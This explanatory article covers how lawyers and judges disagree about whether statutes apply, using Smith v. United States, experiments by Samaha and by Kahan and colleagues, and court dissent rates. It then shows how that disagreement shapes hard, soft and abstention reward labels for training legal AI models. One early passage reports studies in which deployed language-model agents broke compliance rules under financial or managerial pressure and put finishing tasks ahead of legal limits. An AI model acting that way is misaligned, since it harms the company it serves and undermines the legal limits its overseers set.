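# Disagreement among legal experts about whether a statute applies, and its effect on reward labels

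## What is a contested statutory case, and how does a lawyer's answer become a reward?

Legal experts often disagree about whether a statute applies, even when they read the same text and agree on the facts. This disagreement affects how developers train AI language models to answer legal questions and act within the law, because much of that training relies on answers that a person or another model has judged right or wrong. When the experts disagree, someone still has to choose what the model will learn from.

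*Smith v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993, is an example of a contested statutory case. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 924(c), lengthens the prison sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking crime. Smith offered to trade his gun to an undercover police officer for cocaine, but he did not brandish it or threaten anyone with it. Six justices held that he had used a firearm, and three disagreed.

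Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, summarises her opinion as holding that Congress meant the word "use" to be broad and that the government did not have to prove that Smith used the gun as a weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, reading "uses a firearm" in its everyday sense of using it as a weapon. As the Los Angeles Times (1995) later recalled, he argued that nobody says "I use a cane" to mean that he has a cane hanging in his closet.

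The two sides in *Smith* disagreed even though neither lacked training or information, which makes it a contested case. A contested case is a set of facts on which competent lawyers, given the same provision and the same information, disagree about whether the provision applies. The provision is the section or clause at issue, here § 924(c). In a settled case, nearly all competent lawyers give the same answer. For example, they would agree that a dealer who holds a gun to a buyer's head uses a firearm.

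### Facts, meaning and coverage

Whether a statute applies depends on three questions: what happened, what the provision means, and whether the provision, with that meaning, covers what happened. In *Smith*, the justices disagreed about the meaning rather than the trade itself, and once a justice had settled on a meaning, the answer to the third question followed almost automatically.

Lawyers can agree on what a statutory word means and still disagree about whether it covers a particular case. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that "use" of a gun takes more than mere possession. Two lawyers can both accept that ruling and still differ over a dealer who leaves his pistol on the table while he counts the money. Small changes in the facts can matter a great deal. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the Court held that a person who *receives* a gun in exchange for drugs does not "use" it, so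 one party to a trade can "use" the gun while the other does not.

Anyone who collects lawyers' answers has to separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about whether the statute applies to them. A lawyer who answers "not covered" because she doubts an officer's testimony is disputing the facts, not the statute. The usual remedy is to write out the facts and tell every lawyer to accept them.

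It can be unclear whether a statute applies, partly because general words have doubtful applications as well as clear ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. His 1958 example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly keeps out cars and buses, though it is less clear whether it covers bicycles. Doubt can also arise when the word clearly fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) gives the example of an ambulance that comes for an injured visitor. It is certainly a vehicle, but letting it in serves the safety that the rule is for. The entry also describes a 2020 experiment by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, who asked lay people whether various acts broke the rule. Participants most often found a violation when both the text and the purpose forbade the act. They did so less often when only the text forbade it,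 as with mounting a working truck on a pedestal as a monument, and less often still when only the purpose did, as with walking through the park swinging a chainsaw. Both text and purpose therefore affect people's answers, and disagreement is likely when the two conflict.

### One lawyer's doubt and a division between lawyers

In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani presented the facts of *Smith* and several other cases to a total of more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. When asked which reading better fits the ordinary meaning of the text, students could choose the defendant's, *probably* the defendant's, *probably* the government's, or the government's.

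The word "probably" expresses personal uncertainty, which is one expert's own doubt about the answer. Disagreement is a difference between experts, and it can exist without any doubt. If five of ten lawyers are certain that Smith used his gun and the other five are certain that he did not, the group is as divided as it can be, though nobody is unsure. If all ten instead answer "probably the government's reading", they agree despite their doubts. By the definition above, their case is settled even if none of them is very confident in the answer. A survey that accepts only yes or no would not record their doubt.

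### Why developers want lawyers' answers

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey a young field that tries to design AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They note that developers' specifications for model behaviour already require compliance with applicable law, and list the annotation of legal data among the resources for achieving it.

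Writing a rule into a model's instructions does not ensure that the model follows it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) deployed twelve language models as procurement chatbots for a company. Financial incentives, managers' demands, news of peers' unpunished violations and pressure from employees each produced large compliance failures. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a benchmark built on US copyright law, similarly found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of the legal limits on it.

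Besides failing to follow rules, models also have trouble working out what a rule covers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal question answering, has a setting that gives the model the sections the court relied on, so the score depends on how well the model applies the law to the facts. Even with those sections, no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) closed the gap to a good answer.

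*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar weakness in training itself. The paper examines Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, in which a model critiques and ranks answers against written principles and the rankings then train the final model. It separates three steps: creating the rules, applying them, and adjusting the model to fit. The method has no explicit check on whether a rule applies to a given situation. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", the ranking model may count only physical injury as harm on one occasion and damage to reputation on the next, and this inconsistency enters the training signal. Asking lawyers whether a rule applies might not remove the inconsistency, because even very experienced lawyers disagree, as the Supreme Court justices did when they split 6–3 in *Smith*.

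### From answer to reward

A developer first writes down § 924(c), the facts of the trade and a question. A lawyer then answers the question.

The wording of the question already affects the answer. One of the other cases that Farnsworth and colleagues used turned on whether "knowingly", in a child pornography statute, extended to the age of the performer. Among students who mildly wanted the defendant to win, 79% of those who judged ordinary meaning preferred the defendant's reading. Of those who judged the drafters' intent, 42% did. A developer who mixes the two questions will record disagreement that comes from the questionnaire. (These were beginners, so the figures say little about how far practising lawyers would move.)

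Aggregation then combines several answers into one record. The simplest summary is the vote share *p*, the fraction of a defined group of experts who say that the provision covers the case. With the nine justices as the group, *p* for *Smith* is 6/9, or about 0.67. Another common method is to have a further expert, called an adjudicator, decide the cases on which the first annotators differ. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset of Indian Supreme Court judgments with the statutes that apply to them, used roughly this method. When the overlap in wording between two annotations fell below a threshold, a senior legal expert either picked the more accurate one or wrote a version that combined them. This happened in about 37% of cases. Because two lawyers can name the same statute in quite different words, that figure is not a rate of disagreement about coverage.

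The developer then stores one of three main kinds of label. A hard label records a single answer, covered or not covered, as correct. A soft label is a probability, usually the vote share, that serves as the training target. An abstention label treats declining to give a definite answer on coverage as the right response.

| Label | What the record for *Smith* would contain | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
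| Hard | "Covered" | The three dissenting votes |
| Soft | 0.67 | The reasons, and how sure each justice was |
| Abstention | "Give no definite answer on coverage" | Which way the majority went |

The hard label presupposes that the case has a correct answer, which legal philosophers dispute, and that the majority found it. The abstention label also needs care because most existing work uses abstention for a different purpose. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, removed the passage containing the answer from the documents available to the model, and preferred responses that declined to answer. Their models learn to abstain when evidence is missing, but in *Smith* all the evidence was available.

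The stored label now trains a reward model, which is a model that learns from labelled answers to score new ones. Many reward models learn from pairs. Suppose a language model has written two answers about *Smith*, one concluding "covered" and the other "not covered". The hard label makes the first the preferred answer, *y⁺*, and the second the rejected one, *y⁻*. A standard training objective, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is to minimise

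−log σ(*R*(*x*, *y⁺*) − *R*(*x*, *y⁻*)),

where *x* is the question, *R* is the score that the reward model gives, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other, so training widens the gap. Nothing in the formula reflects how close the vote was.

Finally, developers train the policy model, which produces the answers, to earn higher rewards. In one common procedure, the policy model generates several answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A reward model that favours "covered" will therefore produce a policy model whose answers state that bartering a gun is "using" it. Any label noise, meaning a difference between the recorded labels and the target they should record, can affect the policy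 model's answers in the same way.

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) built this whole path for Chinese law, but involved lawyers at a different stage. Legal experts helped define what a good legal answer contains. Fixed rules and a judging language model then scored answers against those criteria, and the team used the scores to form preference pairs for training the reward models. The judging model gave separate marks for an answer's treatment of the parties, the facts, the statutes and the legal decision, without seeing a reference answer. Training against these reward models improved the policy model on every dimension the team measured. In a contested case, though, this design leaves the judging model to assess the conclusion, and there is no lawyer's vote on that case to inspect.

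### Where an automatic grader can replace the reward model

If a computer program can check an answer, developers don't need a learned model to score it. Several legal language models are trained partly with such checks. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds rewards for correctly formatted citations and for citing statutes that exist to a main reward tied to the final evaluation. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) compares the model's final answer with a reference solution and adds a reward for format, but it relies on a second language model to judge legal validity. *LegalΔ* (2025) combines a format reward with a reward for a correct final answer.

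For *Smith*, a program could confirm that § 924(c) exists and that the answer quotes it accurately. No lawyer would object to either check. The program could also compare the answer's conclusion with the reference "covered", but then it uses the hard label as its standard. Removing the reward model removes one source of error, but lawyers still disagree about whether the reference answer is right.

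A model may also learn less when only its conclusion is graded. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, in two ways. One version received 10 points only if it correctly predicted the court's final order. The other received its reward from a larger model that graded its reasoning against a rubric. From a starting score of 4.02, the first version reached 4.31 and the second 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model almost seven times the size. The rubric version took 41.6 hours to train, compared with 18.6 for the other.

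### Two measures of disagreement

A natural measure of disagreement about a single case is the chance that two randomly chosen experts differ. If a share *p* of experts say the statute covers the case, the first expert says "covered" and the second "not covered" with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that they differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For example, if 70% of a large group of lawyers think a provision covers a case, two of them picked at random will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This probability is highest, at 0.5, when the group divides evenly, and falls to about 0.1 when 95% say the case is covered.

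The formula assumes a large group. On a small panel, the first draw changes who is left for the second, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The nine justices in *Smith* form 36 pairs, and 18 of those pairs contain one justice from each side, so the true figure is 0.50, while the formula gives 0.44.

Cohen's kappa describes two annotators over a whole set of cases. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

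κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two lawyers label the same 100 cases. Both say "covered" in 40 and both say "not covered" in 30, so they agree in 70%. The first lawyer says "covered" 60 times and the second 50 times. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed in about 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

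Kappa depends a good deal on the mix of cases. Suppose the two lawyers again agree in 70 cases out of 100, but each now says "covered" 80 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa drops to about 0.06. The lawyers agree as often as before, so when nearly every provision in a set applies, a low kappa is weak evidence that the lawyers are unusually divided.

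## How often do judges and lawyers split on the same statute and facts?

The chance that two experts disagree is easy to compute once a group of them has answered the same question about the same facts. Ordinary legal practice rarely produces such answers, because judges usually decide different cases. A few researchers have therefore written short cases, given them to dozens or hundreds of judges and lawyers, and counted the answers. Depending on the question, the results ranged from near-unanimous agreement to an almost even split.

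### Two cases for 102 appellate judges

In *If the Text Is Clear*, Samaha (2018) gave two invented cases to 102 sitting appellate judges. Of these, 86 were attending a seminar for new appellate judges in 2016 or 2017, and the other 16 sat on an intermediate appeals court in one Midwestern state. Each judge read the facts, the statutory text and the arguments on both sides, then chose a winner without discussing the case with colleagues or writing an opinion.

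In the case Samaha calls Trade Name, Company X is developing a drug called Nova and has shipped it to laboratories for safety testing but has not sold any. Company Y then starts selling a different drug under the same name. The statute bars a company from using a product name that another company has already "used in commerce openly". Company X cites a dictionary definition of "commerce" that includes activities related to buying and selling. Company Y replies that the dictionary's first definition is buying and selling itself, and that courts have required actual sales when reading the same phrase elsewhere in the statute.

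In Election Law, twenty hourly workers leave their factory to vote, and their employer does not pay them for the missing hours. The statute requires employers to allow time for voting "without penalizing them with a reduction in wages". The workers argue that they took home less money. The employer argues that "wages" means pay for work actually done and that going unpaid while absent is not a penalty. Courts have interpreted similar wording this way in statutes on jury duty and medical appointments.

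About half the judges, the control group, saw only this material. In Trade Name, 88% of them found for Company Y, which means that only 12% thought the statute covered its conduct. In Election Law, 39% found for the employer and 61% thought the statute covered the refusal to pay. The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) turns these vote shares into the chance that two judges differ:

- Trade Name: 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21
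- Election Law: 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.48

In one sitting, the same judges reached a fairly strong majority in one case and came close to the maximum possible disagreement of 0.50 in the other. Samaha designed both cases to favour the defendant moderately under a conventional legal analysis, though he found the response to Election Law hard to predict. Most of the judges ruled against the defendant in Election Law, so a developer who used Samaha's expectation as a hard label would have recorded the minority answer.

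These figures are imprecise because each rests on about 50 answers. A 95% confidence interval for the 88% in Trade Name runs from about 76% to 94%, so the chance that two judges differ could range from 11% to 36%. For Election Law, that chance could range from 39% to 50%. Both calculations treat the judges as a random sample, which seminar attendees are not. Most of them had spent less than five years in their current posts, though many had previously been judges elsewhere.

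A small panel can easily miss the majority view in a case like Election Law. If a developer hires three judges at random from a large group that splits 61 to 39 in favor of coverage, and records the panel's majority answer, that answer will be "not covered" about 34% of the time. With the Trade Name split, the panel would contradict the larger group only about 4% of the time.

### Clarity and confidence

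Samaha also asked the judges how clear each statute was on the facts, from 1 (totally unclear) to 5 (totally clear). The control group's average was 3.14 for Trade Name and 2.94 for Election Law, both close to the midpoint, "somewhat clear". Average confidence in the final judgment, measured on a longer scale, was 5.12 and 4.83. The two cases scored similarly on both measures, but the chance of disagreement was more than twice as high in Election Law. A developer who had only the average confidence scores would have had trouble telling which case divided the judges more.

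Leaving out the judges who found the text unclear would not have reduced disagreement much in Election Law either. Thirty-one judges in the control group rated that statute at least somewhat clear (3 or above). Of these, 35% found for the employer and 65% for the workers, so two of them chosen at random would still differ about 46% of the time.

Clarity ratings were more informative in Trade Name. Company Y won the votes of 92% of the judges who rated the statute at 3 or above, and 79% of those who rated it lower. The chance that two judges differ was therefore about 15% in the group that found the text clearer and about a third in the other. (Only 14 judges were in that other group, so a couple of votes would change the figure noticeably.)

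### What an extra source changed

The remaining judges read the same two cases, each with one added source that favoured the plaintiff. In Trade Name, it was a set of legislative committee reports that described the phrase as including distribution for safety testing. In Election Law, it was the administering agency's conclusion that workers should be able to vote without losing money.

Giving experts more legal material does not reliably bring them closer together. In Trade Name, the committee reports reduced support for Company Y from 88% to 71%. In Election Law, the agency's view reduced support for the employer from 39% to 18%. Both shifts favoured the plaintiff by about 20 percentage points, and both are larger than chance alone would usually produce in groups of this size. But the chance that two judges differ rose from 21% to 41% in Trade Name, because the reports moved some judges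 away from a strong majority, and fell from 48% to 30% in Election Law, because the agency's view added to an existing majority.

Judges' confidence changed in the same direction as their agreement, falling from 5.12 to 4.69 among those who saw the committee reports and rising from 4.83 to 5.18 among those who saw the agency's view.

Samaha told the judges to use the extra source only if everything else left the statute fairly or totally unclear (a rating of 1 or 2), and to rate clarity as if they had not seen it. The judges seem to have largely followed these instructions in Trade Name. The average clarity rating went from 3.14 to 3.35, a change that could easily be chance. Among judges who rated the statute 3 or above, support for Company Y was 92% in the control group and 86% among those shown the reports. Among judges who rated it lower, and so were free to use the reports, support fell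 from 79% to 33%.

The results were worse for Election Law, where average clarity rose from 2.94 to 3.50. A difference that large would be unlikely if the agency's view had no effect. Among judges who rated the statute at 3 or above, support for the employer fell from 35% to 15%, although they were instructed to ignore the agency. Samaha treats the drop in support as suggestive because it is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

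This matters for collecting labels because a lawyer who has read an agency's view may be unable to answer as if she had not. If some annotators look up such material and others rely only on the text they are given, they are answering different questions. Samaha notes a related problem in his own design, which is that some judges may have known their home state's law on paid voting time and relied on it in a case meant to be self-contained.

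### Judges, lawyers, students and the public

A larger experiment by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two statutory problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. (These counts are from the abstract and match the stated total of 1,554. The method section gives 225 lawyers and 250 students.) Participants imagined they were judges and decided whether each defendant had violated a statute.

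In the problem called Littering, the defendants leave 400 reusable ten-gallon water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, intending to refill them. The statute prohibits depositing "junk" or "other debris" there. Some participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, while others read that they were construction workers who would drink it themselves while building a border fence.

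In Disclosure, a police officer passes confidential information from an investigation to a private organisation. He knows that the information is confidential but does not know that a statute forbids him to release it. It is a crime to "knowingly violate" that prohibition. If "knowingly" means that he must know the prohibition exists, the officer has a defence. In one version, the organisation is a family-planning centre that supports abortion rights, and in the other it is a religious centre that opposes abortion.

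The public split almost evenly on both versions of Disclosure and on the construction-worker version of Littering. In the aid-worker version of Littering, 65% found a violation. Two members of the public would therefore disagree about 46% to 50% of the time in these cases. The law students split almost evenly on the aid-worker version of Littering, and 38% of them found a violation in the construction-worker version.

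Most lawyers and judges reached the same answers in both versions of each problem. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, a summary of the study by Kahan's own research group, describes the judges as converging on no violation in Littering and a violation in Disclosure. So in the aid-worker version of Littering, the public's majority answer was the opposite of the professionals'. A developer who used lay annotators to save money would have recorded more disagreement on that version and, if it took the majority answer, a different hard label.

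Lawyers whose views are "converging" can still disagree a good deal. Kahan and colleagues report that, within groups of lawyers who share a cultural outlook, between 25% and 40% found a violation in Littering, depending on the group and the version of the case. At those rates, two lawyers from the same group would differ about 38% to 48% of the time. A two-to-one majority like the one in *Smith* falls inside that range.

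Lawyers agreed much more about the officer in the disclosure case than about whether a water container is junk, although the junk question seems easier. Between 82% and 95% of the lawyers in the reported groups found a disclosure violation, so two lawyers from the same group would differ only about 10% to 30% of the time. They agreed this often even though the Supreme Court has read "knowingly" both ways. In a 1971 case it did not require the defendant to know about the regulation he had broken, but in a 1985 case about food stamps it required knowledge that the conduct was unauthorised.

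The article shows the judges' overall splits in bar charts and describes them as "decided majorities", but its regression results allow a rough estimate of the numbers. At average cultural values, a judge's odds of finding a violation in the construction-worker version of Littering were about one fifth of a member of the public's. The public split almost evenly, so the judges' odds were about 1 to 5, which means that about 17% of them found a violation. In the version of Disclosure with the centre that supported abortion rights, the judges' odds were more than four times the public's, which gives about 81%.

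For lawyers, the same method gives estimates of 21% for Littering and 81% for Disclosure, while the reported percentages in those versions range from 25% to 33% and from 83% to 88%. The estimates for judges may therefore be off by about ten points. If they are right, two judges would disagree about 30% of the time on each problem.

### Did cultural values predict the answers?

Kahan and colleagues varied the parties' identities to test whether people read a statute to suit their values. They placed each participant on two scales, hierarchical to egalitarian and individualist to communitarian, based on agreement with four statements, such as one that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights.

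The public's answers varied with these values, although the statute and the water containers were the same whether aid workers or construction workers left them. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found a violation by the aid workers and 41% by the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%.

The team estimated how much more likely people were to find a violation when that result fit their values than when it conflicted with them. The figures below are averages across the two problems, with 95% confidence intervals.

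| Group | Estimated effect of cultural values |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 percentage points (± 6) |
| Law students | 12 points (± 14) |
| Lawyers | 2 points (± 14) |
| Judges | −5 points (± 12) |

The negative figure for judges means their answers leaned slightly against their presumed sympathies, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. The same judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines, as the public did, on questions such as the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, so the result for judges should not be attributed to a lack of strong cultural commitments.

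The study gives good evidence against a large effect on judges and lawyers, and weaker evidence against a small one. For judges, the data fit an effect of zero about 20 times better than an effect of 10 points, but less than three times better than an effect of 5 points. For lawyers, zero and 5 points fit about equally well.

Judges and lawyers can still disagree about a statute even if their cultural values have no effect on how they read it. Kahan and colleagues predicted only that these disagreements would not follow cultural values. If values have no effect, the split among lawyers over the water containers needs another explanation, and a developer probably could not remove it by choosing a politically balanced panel.

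The design also tests only one way in which values could matter. Who left the water had no bearing on what "junk" means, so a judge had a clear legal reason to ignore it. Some legal questions require value judgments, and this experiment cannot show whether judges with different values agree on those. Judges also sometimes fail to ignore irrelevant facts. Samaha cites an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges spent more time and effort on an international criminal case, and legally irrelevant facts still influenced their decisions.

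### Agreement about a word

In one experiment, 96 American judges answered part of Hart's question about vehicles in the park by deciding whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. The list included an ambulance, a bicycle, a golf cart, a toy car and a zip line. Separate groups of 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia and 201 members of the public did the same task. The judges' answers closely resembled the students', and both resembled the public's.

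Only some of the participants relied on their ordinary understanding of "vehicle". The others saw a made-up word in its place, with either a dictionary definition or examples of usage, so that they could not use what they already knew. This second group's answers measure how people apply a definition or a set of examples, and pooling all the judges would mix those differences with disagreement about the word "vehicle" itself.

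The task also does not involve applying a rule. As the ambulance example showed, something can be a vehicle and still leave doubt about whether the ban covers it, so agreement about the word does not show how much judges would agree about coverage. The results do suggest that lawyers and lay people understand an everyday noun in much the same way, so the gap between them in Littering probably comes more from how they read a prohibition than from what they think "junk" means in conversation.

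### Why there is no general rate

None of these experiments measures how often judges disagree about statutes in general, because the researchers chose cases that were open to dispute. Samaha gave both sides plausible arguments, and Kahan and colleagues picked problems that neither dictionaries nor grammar rules could settle. This is a sensible way to study how judges handle doubt, but it leaves out questions any competent lawyer would answer at once.

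The overall rate of disagreement depends heavily on how many cases are contested. Suppose two lawyers differ 40% of the time in contested cases and 2% of the time in settled ones. If 5% of cases are contested, they will differ on about 4% overall. If half are contested, they will differ on 21%. The experiments help estimate the rate of disagreement in contested cases, but not how common those cases are.

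Samaha's study had 102 judges but only two cases, and the chance of disagreement was 21% in one and 48% in the other. The average, about 35%, matches neither case and would change if he had written a third, so recruiting more judges would not produce a general rate. To estimate one, a researcher would have to define a pool of questions, draw from it at random and put each question to several lawyers. For a developer, the natural pool is the legal questions that users ask its model.

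Samaha asked the judges how often they conclude that a statute's text is ambiguous or vague, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Most answers were 3, 4 or 5. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a general figure, but it concerns appeals, and parties are unlikely to appeal over points that nobody disputes. The answers also reflect each judge's own doubts, not how often judges disagree with each other.

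The experiments resemble data labelling more than an actual court case. The judges read a short written summary and answered alone, much as a paid annotator would. In a real appeal, they would read full briefs, hear oral argument and deliberate with colleagues, and it is hard to predict whether this would increase or reduce their disagreement.

The table lists the results by case. The ranges for lawyers come from groups that share a cultural outlook, and the figures for Kahan's judges are the rough estimates from the regression results.

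| Study and sample | Question | Said "covered" | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaha: 50 appellate judges | Is safety testing before sale "used in commerce openly"? | 12% | 21% |
| Samaha: 51 appellate judges who also saw committee reports | Same question | 29% | 41% |
| Samaha: 49 appellate judges | Does refusing pay for voting time penalise workers with a reduction in wages? | 61% | 48% |
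| Samaha: 49 appellate judges who also saw the agency's view | Same question | 82% | 30% |
| Kahan and colleagues: lawyers | Are reusable water containers junk or debris? | 25–40% | 38–48% |
| Kahan and colleagues: state judges | Same question, construction-worker version | about 17% | about 28% |
| Kahan and colleagues: public | Same question, both versions | about 50%, and 65% | 46–50% |
| Kahan and colleagues: lawyers | Does an officer "knowingly violate" a prohibition he has never heard of? | 82–95% | 10–30% |
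| Kahan and colleagues: state judges | Same question, version with the centre supporting abortion rights | about 81% | about 30% |

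## What do votes in decided cases add?

Samaha and Kahan's team each put the same facts to many judges but could test only two cases. Courts decide thousands of real cases, and their records cover far more statutes than any experiment. These records can show disagreement through split votes among judges who sit together, a reversal by a higher court, or a conflict between two courts that faced the same question. However, they leave out disputes that the parties keep out of court and disagreement that judges choose not to make public.

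### Dissents in American courts

The US Supreme Court divides in most of the cases it hears. According to the American Bar Association's *Narrow unanimity, strange bedfellows, and a transitional term* (2021), the justices were unanimous in 43% of cases in the 2020 Term, which began in October 2020. In a law firm's presentation, *Supreme Court Update*, Wells and Blodger (2023) put the figure at 29% for the 2021 Term and 45% for the 2022 Term.

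*Statutory Interpretation in the 2020s* (Leib and Donnelly, 2023) examined 87 statutory cases from those three Terms. Leib and Donnelly wrote in the Star Tribune that the justices were unanimous in 37% of them, close to the 39% average for all cases over the same period. The latest of these Terms ended in 2023, and the overall rate moved by 16 points in a single year, so the current figure could be quite different.

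Two randomly chosen justices differ less often than the 63% dissent rate, because a divided vote still leaves some pairs of justices in agreement. An 8–1 vote splits eight of the 36 pairs (22%), and a 5–4 vote splits 20 (56%). Two randomly chosen justices would have differed in about 14% of the 87 cases if every divided statutory case had been 8–1, and in about 35% if every one had been 5–4.

The federal courts of appeals usually sit in panels of three and record far fewer dissents. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) found dissents in 2.6% of the cases those courts decided on the merits between 1990 and 2007. In a sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, which tend to deal with harder or more important cases, the rate was 7.8%. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2015), an essay by a federal judge, gives rates for individual circuits, or regional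 appeals courts, that range from 1.0% in the Eleventh to 4.8% in the Sixth. All these figures are old, and they mix statutory questions with others.

| Court and cases | Period | Cases with a dissent | Chance that two judges differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, all cases | 2020 Term | 57% | 13–32% |
| Supreme Court, all cases | 2021 Term | 71% | 16–39% |
| Supreme Court, all cases | 2022 Term | 55% | 12–31% |
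| Supreme Court, statutory cases | 2020–2022 Terms | 63% | 14–35% |
| Courts of appeals, published opinions | 1989–1991 | 7.8% | about 5% |
| Courts of appeals, all merits decisions | 1990–2007 | 2.6% | about 2% |

The last column assumes full panels of nine or three judges. In that column, two appeals judges disagree in about 5% of published cases, whereas the appellate judges in Samaha's control groups disagreed 21% and 48% of the time. Samaha chose doubtful cases, which explains part of the gap. Judges on real panels may also keep some of their disagreement to themselves.

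### Suppressed dissent

Epstein and colleagues use the term "dissent aversion" for a judge's reluctance to dissent even when he disagrees with the majority. Writing a dissent takes time, and it makes work for colleagues, who may resent it. In the published appeals opinions, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was none. The benefit to the dissenter is usually small. In a sample of Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion, the Court later cited the dissent 0.24 times on average and the majority opinion 7.81 times.

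A larger panel has more chances to produce a dissent, so Epstein and colleagues checked whether size alone could explain the Supreme Court's higher rate. Suppose each of *n* judges independently favours the appellant with probability *p*, and disagreement leads to a dissent with probability *d*. The judges all agree with probability *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the chance of at least one dissent is

*d*[1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*].

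With *p* = 0.7 and no suppression (*d* = 1), the formula gives 63% for three judges and 96% for nine, so the larger panel raises the rate by about half. But the Supreme Court's actual long-run rate, about 62%, was roughly eight times the rate in published appeals opinions.

That comparison doesn't prove that judges suppress dissents, because the Supreme Court also hears harder cases. Differences among the appeals courts are better evidence. Dissents were rarer in circuits with heavier caseloads and in circuits with fewer judges, where the same colleagues sit together more often. A heavier caseload might contain more routine appeals, but there is no obvious reason why a statute would be clearer in a small circuit.

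Supreme Court justices sometimes drop their disagreement too. They vote privately soon after argument and can change their votes before the Court publishes its decision. Epstein and colleagues cite a study that found at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases from the 1969 to 1985 Terms, generally towards the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority 22.5% of the time when he began in the minority, but moved to the dissent only 3.3% of the time when he began in the majority. Some justices may have switched because they were persuaded.

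Suppressing dissent can change who wins. If one judge on a panel feels strongly and the other two lean mildly the other way, one of those two may give in to avoid conflict, and the other may then follow. The recorded vote is then 3–0 for a result that two of the three judges initially opposed.

### Which disputes reach a court

Suppressed dissent makes the recorded rate of disagreement too low. The selection of cases probably has the opposite effect, because people tend not to litigate questions with obvious answers. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out this argument in 1984, and Klerman and Lee review the model and later evidence in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025).

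Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the conduct went past that standard. Neither side knows exactly where its case lies, so each makes an estimate, with some error, and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*,

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of that chance, *C* is the combined cost of a trial, *S* is the combined cost of settling, and *J* is the sum at stake.

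If a trial over $100,000 would cost the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement, they will go to trial when their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. A plaintiff who thinks her case lies exactly on the standard puts her chance at 50%. A defendant who places the case one standard deviation lower puts her chance at 16%, so they go to trial. If both sides instead place the case two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, they are still one standard deviation apart, but their estimates of her chance fall to 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

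There is strong evidence that litigated disputes differ from settled ones, but weaker evidence that they are the close ones. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice files and judged whether an error had occurred. Claims without an error, the weaker ones, went to trial 23% of the time, compared with 10% for claims with an error. A study of New York City cases found little or no selection in which disputes went to trial. Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs would win about half of trials under certain conditions, has received only modest support.

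The doubt in their model is also the parties' own, and it is often about the facts. Two sides can be unsure whether a driver was careless enough to be liable even if every judge would read the statute the same way. Selection therefore probably raises the rate of disagreement about whether a statute applies, but we can't tell from the model by how much.

Supreme Court cases go through another round of selection, because the justices choose nearly all of their own docket. The courts of appeals decide more than 40,000 cases a year, while the justices had 59 for argument in the 2022 Term. In Leib and Donnelly's count, only 10 of 87 cases produced the expected ideological split, but Vladeck (2023) argues in *Bonus 48* that the justices' choice of cases makes it hard to generalise from this sample.

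Selection also makes countries difficult to compare. About two-thirds of US cases settle, while in other countries the share is often 20% or lower, according to Klerman and Lee. A court in a country with few settlements probably hears more easy disputes, so a lower dissent rate there needn't mean that its statutes are clearer. Some courts publish no dissents, including the Court of Justice of the European Union, which issues a single judgment and so has a recorded dissent rate of zero however much its judges disagree.

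There is no reason to expect selection and suppression to cancel out. Estimates of how many litigated cases are hard also vary widely. Fischman (2021), in *How Many Cases Are Easy?*, notes that many judges put the share at roughly 10%, while economic models of selection predict that only hard cases remain in trial and appellate courts.

### Reversals and conflicts between courts

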